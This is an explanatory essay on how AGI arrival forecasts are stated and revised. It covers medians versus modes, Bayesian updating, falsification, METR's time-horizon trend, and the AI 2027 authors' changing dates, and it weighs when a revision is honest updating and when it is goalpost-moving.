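# Revising AGI Timelines After Missed Dates: Rational Updating or Moving the Goalposts

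## What an AGI forecast says and when a date has been missed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company leaders and forecasting websites publish dates for its arrival, and many have revised their dates, some more than once. Forecasters usually describe a revision as a response to evidence. Critics often call it goalpost-moving, which means changing the target or the standard of success after the result is known, so that the forecaster is never counted wrong. The dispute is partly about AI, but much of it is about statistics, because a forecaster's "2030" can mean several different things.

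### Timelines as spreads of probability

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a prediction of when an AI milestone will arrive. Properly stated, a timeline spreads probability over dates, from next year to the far future, and leaves some for the possibility that the milestone never arrives. In conversation, almost everyone gives just one number.

Usually that number is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The forum note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* guesses that most people mean the median, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and the research group Epoch AI all use it when they define their terms. The ordinary average works badly because anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive, due to an earlier catastrophe or a permanent ban, has no finite average date to report, though they can still average over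 the cases in which it does arrive. The median still gives a date as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability.

The modal year is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and it usually comes before the median. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away, so a typical forecast puts much of the probability in the next few years, followed by a long right tail in which the probability declines slowly. A forecaster can therefore believe, without contradiction, that 2028 is the most likely year and that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of it.

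Confusion between the mode and the median has already produced headlines. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. They then released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which names the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror among others. The model's headline date was calculated by setting every input to its median value. This can give a noticeably different date from the median of many simulated runs, so the headline date was not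 strictly a median either. The organisation also admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so it shared the fault. The forecasters' medians had moved later, but comparing a mode with a median cannot show by how much.

### How a median slides

A median can also move without any change in the forecaster's opinions. Suppose, for illustration, that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2031. The median is the end of 2028. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, only the other 60% of the original probability remains. Half of that is 30 points, and adding them to the original 40% gives 70%, so the new median is the end of 2031.

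| When AGI arrives | Chance, seen from the start of 2026 | Chance, seen from the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 40% | 0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 17% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 33% |
| After 2031, or never | 30% | 50% |

Apart from the zero, each figure in the right-hand column is the figure to its left divided by 0.6. The forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and still thinks 2029–2031 exactly twice as likely as 2028. But the median moved three years later while only two years passed, so it is now four years away instead of three. Someone who hears only the medians will conclude that AGI keeps getting further away, and will probably miss that the chance of it arriving in 2028 has gone up.

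The median moves further away because the forecast has a long tail. In the example, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not already come, falls over time. If that chance were constant, the median would stay the same number of years away for as long as people waited. The shift is consistent with the conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, because the 40% chance of an early arrival balances it.

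This arithmetic justifies only a limited shift. In January 2026, the forecaster could have calculated and published where the median would move if 2027 ended without AGI. A move from 2028 to 2031 needs no further defence, but a move to 2040 does because it means the forecaster has changed their mind about something other than how much time has passed. In practice, two years of news about AI may also move the median well before or after 2031.

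### Four kinds of missed date

People say that a forecaster "missed" a date in at least four situations, and only one of them comes close to a refutation.

That one is the failure of a confident prediction, such as a forecaster giving AGI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecaster gave the actual outcome a 5% chance, while the forecaster in the table gave it 60%. The result favours the more cautious forecaster by twelve to one. This does not strictly disprove the confident forecast, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but a single probabilistic forecast can hardly do worse. A forecaster who gave a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date fails just as badly if it arrives by then.

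A missed median date counts much less against a forecaster. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, so about half of an accurate forecaster's medians should pass without the event. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028. The forecaster in the table gave that outcome 50%, and a sceptic gave it 95%. The evidence favours the sceptic by a little less than two to one, which is worth recording but does not settle which of them is right. A long run of missed medians would be more damaging, since ten accurate, independent forecasts would all miss this way only about one time in a thousand. But AGI forecasts are far from independent, because one wrong assumption about the speed of progress can affect many of them.

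The date in a scenario is different again, because it belongs to a single path described in detail. Kokotajlo and colleagues described their scenario as one of many possible futures. They wrote it period by period, asking at each stage what would come next. Scenarios written this way tend to have earlier dates than their writers' own forecasts, because a step can take much longer than its most likely length but only a little less. For example, if a scenario has four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen, it lasts two years when every step takes its most likely length. The chance that all four do so is 13%, and the average total is more than three and a half years.

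A scenario's dates are still useful after they pass, because readers can compare the scenario with what happened and estimate whether events are moving faster or slower than it described. *AI 2027* has chapters for mid-2025, when AI agents impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks, and for late 2025, when a fictional company builds the world's largest data centres. Readers can make this comparison even if nobody was confident that AGI would come in 2027.

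A forecaster may also withdraw a date before it arrives, as happened with the headline year of *AI 2027*. As of early December 2026, 2027 has not begun and so cannot have been missed, but the *AI 2027* authors have already revised their forecasts, first towards later dates and then towards earlier ones. An early revision can be the best kind, because the forecaster responds to evidence without waiting for the date to pass. It can also be a way to abandon a forecast that looks likely to fail before anyone scores it. Either way, the old forecast stays on the record, and the probabilities that *AI 2027* published in April 2025 can still be scored when 2027 ends.

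### Forecasts of different things

Two people who both forecast "AGI" may have different events in mind, and the gap between their dates can be larger than any revision. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reviewed expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median estimate for when machines would accomplish every task better or more cheaply than people was 2047, but they gave only a 20% chance that machines could automate all occupations by 2079. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so the two answers should be close together. The respondents may have imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines could do, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions.

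Forecasting sites try to avoid such trouble with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question is settled, but these bring their own difficulties. In February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, under a definition with four conditions, one of which concerns robotics. 80,000 Hours considers that definition both too strict and too loose. A system that could do most remote office work might fail it for lack of robotic skill, and a system that passed might be unable to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. *AI 2027* forecasts something else, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with separate dates for the automation of coding. Comparing any of these dates without checking what each one forecasts repeats the newspapers' mistake. A forecaster who switches targets without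 saying so has moved the goalposts, although sceptics and enthusiasts disagree about which definition was the original.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters revise their dates before AGI arrives because they watch intermediate measures. The most influential of these is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate.

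METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the typical time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The fit amounts to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the curve falls. A stricter standard of 80% gives a shorter horizon.

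A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. The model typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. The horizon does not imply that the model can do any two hours of a person's job, because the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer who lacks an employee's background.

Forecasters care most about the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, and at 131 days for models since 2023. It gave Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes. Five doublings would take that figure to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.8 years at the faster one. So a forecaster who ties AGI to month-long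 tasks can move a date by most of a year just by choosing which period to extrapolate from.

Forecasters have used the measure to revise in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps, and he used this as evidence when revising his AGI dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported faster progress than she had expected. In January 2026 she had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and with ten months left she judged her forecast much too conservative.

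Her evidence was noisy. The plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test it, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update in November, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind the new figures are estimates.

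The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

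It is harder to judge how well the tasks represent real work. Some of METR's November tests called for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to calculate that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer than those on real tasks inside the two companies. A forecaster can therefore accept METR's trend and still doubt that it will lead to AGI on schedule.

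Forecasters can therefore have honest reasons to change their dates, but they can also do so to avoid being wrong. Each revision, whether to an earlier or later date, can be judged by whether the evidence justified it and the forecaster kept the old forecast and its target visible, or whether the forecaster changed the terms so that no outcome could count as a miss.

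## Checks that separate updating from evasion

A forecaster who misses a date can nearly always explain the miss. A chip shortage may have slowed AI companies, the milestone may have been badly defined, or AGI may be only a little late. Some such explanations are true, so critics cannot dismiss them all. Philosophers of science have long argued about how to tell a reasonable revision of a theory from an evasion, and probability theory shows how far evidence should move a forecast.

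### Why a rescue is always possible

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) described how in 1919 he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have failed if photographs had shown no such shift. Adler's theory fitted whatever people did. For example, feelings of inferiority could explain both why one man drowns a child and why another dies trying to save one. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected something else. He added that both sides must agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory.

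Popper described two ways to avoid refutation. One is to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail, as he said astrologers do. A forecaster who says only that AGI is "coming soon" is doing this. The other is to make testable predictions and, when they fail, reinterpret both the theory and the evidence until they agree, as he said the followers of Marx did. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2027, then in 2028 reinterprets "AGI" to include the AI that already exists, is doing something similar.

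A failed prediction rarely shows which belief was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to knowledge in general, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. A predicted date for AGI rests on many assumptions of this kind, including how fast computing power will grow, how well benchmarks reflect real work, and how much AI will speed up AI research. If the date passes without AGI, at least one assumption was wrong, but we can't identify it by logic alone.

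Popper accepted this. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017) collects passages from Popper's first book that list ways to save a theory from refutation. Its defenders can add an auxiliary hypothesis, change a definition, question the experimenter's reliability or question the theorist's competence. All four have equivalents in arguments about AGI: naming a bottleneck that nobody had mentioned before, redefining AGI, dismissing the benchmark and dismissing the critic. Popper's rule was that scientists should decide not to save a threatened theory by such means, and should test it afresh if they find that somebody has. He also thought that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on how people treat it. The forecast "AGI by 2030" can therefore be open to refutation when one person makes it but not when another does.

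### Repairs that take new risks

Popper's rule would be too strict if it banned all new assumptions. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that place in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without success, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. Although only the first assumption was right, both were legitimate when Le Verrier proposed them because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets.

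In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) argued that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme has unsolved problems from the start. When Newton published his theory, people already knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it led to successful predictions of surprising new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet. In a degenerating programme, supporters adjust the theory only to fit facts that are already known. His example was Marxism, whose supporters explained the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956 after they happened.

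Many forecasters who expect AGI soon have what Lakatos called a hard core, the belief that present methods will lead to AGI with more computing power and better training. Their dates belong to the protective belt, the assumptions they can revise without giving up that belief, so changing a date is not in itself a fault. Sceptics often have a hard core too, the belief that present methods lack something essential, and their protective belt is a list of tasks that AI cannot do. If AI then does one of the tasks, a sceptic may replace it with another. By Lakatos's standard, either group makes progress when its revised views correctly predict something its rivals did not expect, and degenerates when it only explains what has already happened.

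Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to become progressive. He wrote that this may take decades, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as the record stays public. This is reasonable for a young science, but it lets a forecaster who has repeatedly missed dates ask for patience almost indefinitely.

### "Just off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he catalogued how they explained the ones that turned out wrong. One common defence was that they were "just off on timing" and the event would still happen. Others said that it had almost happened, that an unforeseeable shock had prevented it, or that they had made the safer mistake. The experts used such defences mostly when they had been wrong, which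 suggests that many were protecting their views.

Any of these defences can be true in a particular case. But a forecaster who defends an AGI timeline as "just off on timing" is conceding that the forecast was wrong, since a timeline is only about timing. The forecaster can still believe that AGI is coming. How wrong the forecast was depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to later dates.

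### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified revision. Its most convenient form uses odds, the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. For rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if A is true as it is if B is true.

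Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The chance that some model will pass a difficult test by the end of the year is 60% under fast progress and 20% under slow progress. If a model passes, the likelihood ratio is three to one, and the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 75%. If none does, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one to two, and the probability falls to 33%.

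The forecaster can turn this into a revised AGI forecast. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, and the test matters only as a sign of speed. The forecast then starts at 50%, rises to 65% if a model passes and falls to 40% if none does. A jump to 90% would be too large on this evidence, since even certainty about fast progress would justify only 80%.

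Evidence that both hypotheses predicted equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the odds between them, however impressive it looks. Almost everyone expects new AI models to be better than old ones, so a new benchmark record supports short timelines only if it came sooner or was larger than people with long timelines expected.

### Why an honest forecast can drift

In the example, the forecaster can calculate before the test that the chance of a pass is 40%. The two possible revised estimates, weighted by their chances, then average to the original estimate: 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that it covers the size of revisions as well as their direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

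AGI forecasts have this lopsided shape. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, including a 10% chance that it arrives this year. If it arrives this year, the figure rises to 100%. If it does not, the figure falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The probability-weighted average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5, as the rule requires. So the forecaster has a 90% chance of lowering the figure by just under 6 points and a 10% chance of raising it by 50.

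The fall continues for as long as AGI does not come. If the 50 points are spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, and no other news matters, the figure goes from 50% to 44%, then to 38%, 29% and 17%, and reaches zero at the end of 2030. A critic could plot these numbers and accuse the forecaster of retreating every year, although the forecaster could have published the whole series at the start. Until AGI arrives, the record includes only years without it, and an unbiased forecast should drift this way in those years, so drift alone does not prove bias.

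Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an example in which a probability rises because nothing happens. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the remaining three weeks. If he has a one in two chance of making a gaffe each week, his chance of winning starts at one in eight, then rises to one in four after one quiet week and one in two after a second. An observer who raises the estimate after each quiet week is rational, because in seven cases out of eight it eventually drops to zero.

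The rule does exclude drift that a forecaster can predict. If they expect to hold a lower probability next year, even after averaging over every possible outcome, including an early arrival, then today's probability is too high. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated a related requirement, the reflection principle: P_now(A given P_later(A) = x) = x. Someone who learns that next year they will give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 should give it that chance now. Philosophers have found exceptions, such as people who expect to be drunk or to have forgotten something important. But a forecaster who keeps saying "I will probably have to shorten my timeline again" should shorten it now if they trust their future judgment.

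### "Always five years away"

Critics often joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. A forecaster can keep saying so without contradiction if they assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, which keeps the median the same distance away. For a median of five years, that chance is about 13%. Likewise, a radioactive atom that has survived for a century is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one.

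But someone who keeps saying this indefinitely is treating the 13% as certain. A more cautious forecaster might start by giving equal weight to two hypotheses: a constant yearly chance of 13%, which puts the median five years away, and one of about 1.4%, which puts it fifty years away. The chance of ten years without AGI is 25% under the five-year hypothesis, since each five-year period has a one-half chance of passing without it, and 87% under the fifty-year hypothesis. Ten years without AGI is therefore about 3.5 times as likely under the fifty-year hypothesis, so the weight on the five-year hypothesis drops from 50% to about 22%, and after twenty years to about 8%.

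| Years passed without AGI | Weight on the five-year hypothesis | Forecaster's overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13 years away |
| 10 | 22% | 32 years away |
| 20 | 8% | 44 years away |

This forecaster's median date moves later by much more than a year for each year that passes. The shift follows from Bayes' rule, though it would look bad on a chart. Someone who says "five years" at every point looks steadier but has ignored two decades of evidence.

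Real forecasters also see AI improving, so the absence of AGI is not their only evidence. A forecaster could fairly keep a five-year median for a decade if other news favoured the five-year hypothesis strongly enough to cancel the 3.5 to one against it, but they would have to name that news. A decade without AGI supports someone who has always said "fifty years" by only a modest 3.5 to one, which a few large and unexpected advances could outweigh.

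### When someone changes their mind too often

Forecasters who revise repeatedly can look unprincipled even if they explain each revision. The economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a test for unprincipled revision that uses only the sequence of probabilities, so it doesn't require judging the evidence.

The test compares how much a person's probability moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability; it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become more certain of the answer.

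Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the equality. An observer starts with a 25% probability that both will be heads, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second, for a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

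The result follows from the conservation of expected evidence. When someone moves from probability p to probability q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational person's q averages p, so this difference averages zero. It averages more than zero if the person tends to slip back towards 50%, repeatedly becoming confident and then losing that confidence. When p is exactly 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so the test cannot detect any error in that step.

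The test works well for large groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others.

One person's record on one question rarely settles whether they were updating or evading. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should average 0.25 of movement by the time the answer is known, but chance can push it far higher. The two economists prove that such a forecaster would exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take about 130 revisions of 10 percentage points each, or eight or nine swings between 30% and 70%. Hardly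 anyone has published even eight or nine revisions of an AGI forecast.

Stubbornness is even harder to detect. It is never possible to conclude with any confidence from a single record that a forecast moved too little, because some honest forecasts, like the one about the politician, change in tiny steps. The test also cannot identify someone who updates rationally within a mistaken picture of the world, since it checks consistency, not accuracy.

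Many AGI forecasters publish a date without probabilities, which makes their revisions hard to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be likely for a rational person if nobody knows how widely that person's probability was spread. An average date that jumps from 2030 to 2045 and back could reflect small changes in the chance of a very late arrival. A median date is no easier to test, because it can shift without any change of opinion. A chart of someone's changing dates is therefore not enough to show that they are irrational. Critics need the probabilities the person gave over time for AGI arriving by a fixed date, and usually the reasons for each change.

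### Five checks on a revision

Since the sequence of numbers seldom decides the matter, a fair judgment has to look at how the forecaster revised. Five questions follow from the theory:

1. Did the forecaster state the forecast as probabilities beforehand?
2. Does the forecaster name the evidence, and does the size of the revision fit it?
3. Is the target the same? If not, has the forecaster declared the change and recorded the loss on the old target?
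4. Does the new forecast risk new failures by stated dates?
5. Would the forecaster apply the same standard to news in the other direction?

A forecaster can pass all five checks and still be wrong about AGI, because they concern honesty and method. Failing one does not prove a bad motive, since people are often careless.

Probabilities published in advance establish how much a miss should count, which is what Popper wanted when he asked for criteria of refutation beforehand. They also prevent forecasters from claiming later that they were more cautious than they were. The check is weak against forecasts so spread out that nothing in the next decade could count against them. It can also miss people who publish several forecasts, such as a scenario, a model and a personal guess, and afterwards quote whichever did best. And it penalizes people who speak honestly but casually about dates, whose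 views may be sound even though nobody can score them.

The check on evidence is whether the forecaster can point to something specific, such as a benchmark result that came earlier than they expected. The strength of that evidence also matters. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AGI forecaster with the same habit would revise their timeline after every product launch but hardly change it when a long-standing assumption failed. Another common error is counting the same news twice. Five benchmarks that rise because of one improvement in training are much weaker evidence than five independent surprises.

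This check can make an honest change of model look like evasion. Bayes' rule requires the forecaster to have already listed every hypothesis and worked out what each one predicts, which nobody has done for AGI. A forecaster may find a mistake in a formula, or hear a good argument for the first time, and rightly change a forecast in a week when nothing happened in AI. Since the forecaster never gave the new idea a probability, Bayes' rule can't be used to work out how large the change should be. The best substitute is to publish the old model's forecast using the new data alongside the new model's forecast using the old data. Readers can then see how much of the revision came from events and how much from rethinking. This matters for *AI 2027*, whose authors have revised both their inputs and their model. A change of model deserves more suspicion if the forecaster makes it only when the old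 model is about to fail.

Changing the target can also be honest. Suppose a forecaster says that a system able to pass a certain exam would be AGI, and a system then passes it but cannot do an ordinary office job. The exam was a poor definition, and adopting a better one is sensible. But the forecaster should also say that the system met the old definition and that any prediction to the contrary was wrong, whatever the new definition is. The check most easily misses a change in what the same words mean. For example, "virtually all cognitive tasks" can mean 90% of tasks to someone who wants AGI to have arrived and 99.9% to someone who does not. The check also does not measure accuracy, so a person who keeps a bad definition for twenty years passes.

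A new forecast should then include predictions that could fail, as Le Verrier's did when he told astronomers where to look. A forecaster who moves AGI from 2027 to 2032 could say what METR's time horizon should be by the end of 2028 if the new date is right, and what result would make them revise again. Predictions that rival forecasters share count for little, but a forecaster can appear to pass the check by listing them. The check is also harder to apply to people who expect AGI in 2070, since they may sincerely expect nothing dramatic for years. They can still take a risk by giving low probabilities to particular near-term achievements. A few early failures should not be enough to reject the new forecast, for the reason Lakatos gave, but they should be recorded.

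The last check is whether someone treats opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. The priest Friedrich Spee described this fault in his 1631 account of witch trials, in which a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt and so did a good one, because witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous. An AGI forecaster reasons in the same way if a strong new model shows that AGI is near, while a weak one shows that the companies must be hiding something better. So does a sceptic who takes an AI's failures as evidence that it cannot reason and its successes as evidence only that the task never needed reasoning.

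Critics can seldom tell from a single revision whether a forecaster does this, because they cannot observe how the forecaster would have treated the opposite news. They can look at how the same person handled earlier news, or ask before a result what each outcome would mean. Revisions need not be the same size to meet the same standard. In the example of the difficult test, a pass correctly raised the forecast by 15 points and a failure correctly lowered it by 10. The check also misses people who overreact to good and bad news alike. Critics should apply it to themselves too. When the evidence for a shorter timeline is as strong as the evidence for a longer one, they should not accept the shorter one as a response to evidence and reject the longer one as an excuse.

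## How the AI 2027 authors lengthened their forecasts in 2025

At the start of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, had a median of 2027 for AGI. His co-author Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had a median of 2032. A year later, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. Both men define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

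### The medians and the reasons for them

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians going back to 2018. For most of that period, the medians had been getting earlier. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, which he worked out from the 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. It fell to about 2050 in early 2020, to 2030 that November, and to 2027 in December 2022, where it stayed for two years. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after AI progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks far exceeded his expectations, and to 2035 by mid-2024.

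| When stated | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts in Kokotajlo's series are for different events. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", his November 2023 figure was for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry refers to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The AI Futures Project quotes the original statements, but the early part of the series is only a rough guide to how his timelines changed.

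Kokotajlo first lengthened his forecast in February 2025. He said he was convinced by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, who had argued that even after AI matched the best humans on a benchmark of research engineering, it would still have to close several gaps before it could do the real job. He added that the slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions.

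The same work had instead shortened Lifland's timeline. In December 2024, early versions of the model he and Jurkovic were building gave shorter timelines than he expected, and AI scores on the benchmark, METR's RE-Bench, were higher than he expected, so he moved his forecast from 2035 to 2032. By April, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland set his own median for that milestone at 2030, because the model might be wrong or incomplete, and added a year to reach AGI. Forecasters who start far apart and take the same argument seriously should move closer together, as these two did.

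Lifland then moved his forecast to 2033 in July, citing corrections to the model and "downlift" (evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down). In November he moved it to 2035 because of interim results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he changed it to "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, because events were running somewhat slower than the scenario.

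The passage of time explains very little of the shift in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, so both must have changed their views too. If Kokotajlo gave AGI a 5% chance in April 2025 of arriving by the following January, its failure to arrive should have moved his median to the date at which his old forecast reached 52.5%, probably a few months later. His median actually moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half.

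### A scenario named after its most likely year

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication it was no longer his median, but it was still his mode, the year he thought most likely. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, said on launch day that the team had kept 2027 for that reason and because it "would be annoying to change". His Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

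The authors therefore considered AGI by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, but less likely than not. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implies a probability below 50%, and Lifland's median of 2031 implies a good deal less. The superhuman coder should come before AGI, and after Lifland's revisions in June, the two versions of the model gave it about a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

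Forecasts with this shape were common at the time. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms pointed out that the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts also peaked around the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

Most readers would not have learned any of this from the front page, where Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but left the later medians to a footnote. Even Zvi, who followed the project closely, lost track of the dates. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication, although Kokotajlo had announced the move in February.

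Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, criticized the presentation that spring. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he observed that all three forecasters in the authors' own appendix allowed that superhuman coding might arrive much later, even after 2050, and that only one was as much as 50% confident of it by 2027. He thought the appendix was reasonable but that its uncertainty never came through in a story written like a thriller. He and the authors hardly differed on this part of the forecast, but they disagreed about what an ordinary reader would take from it, and Marcus had the better case.

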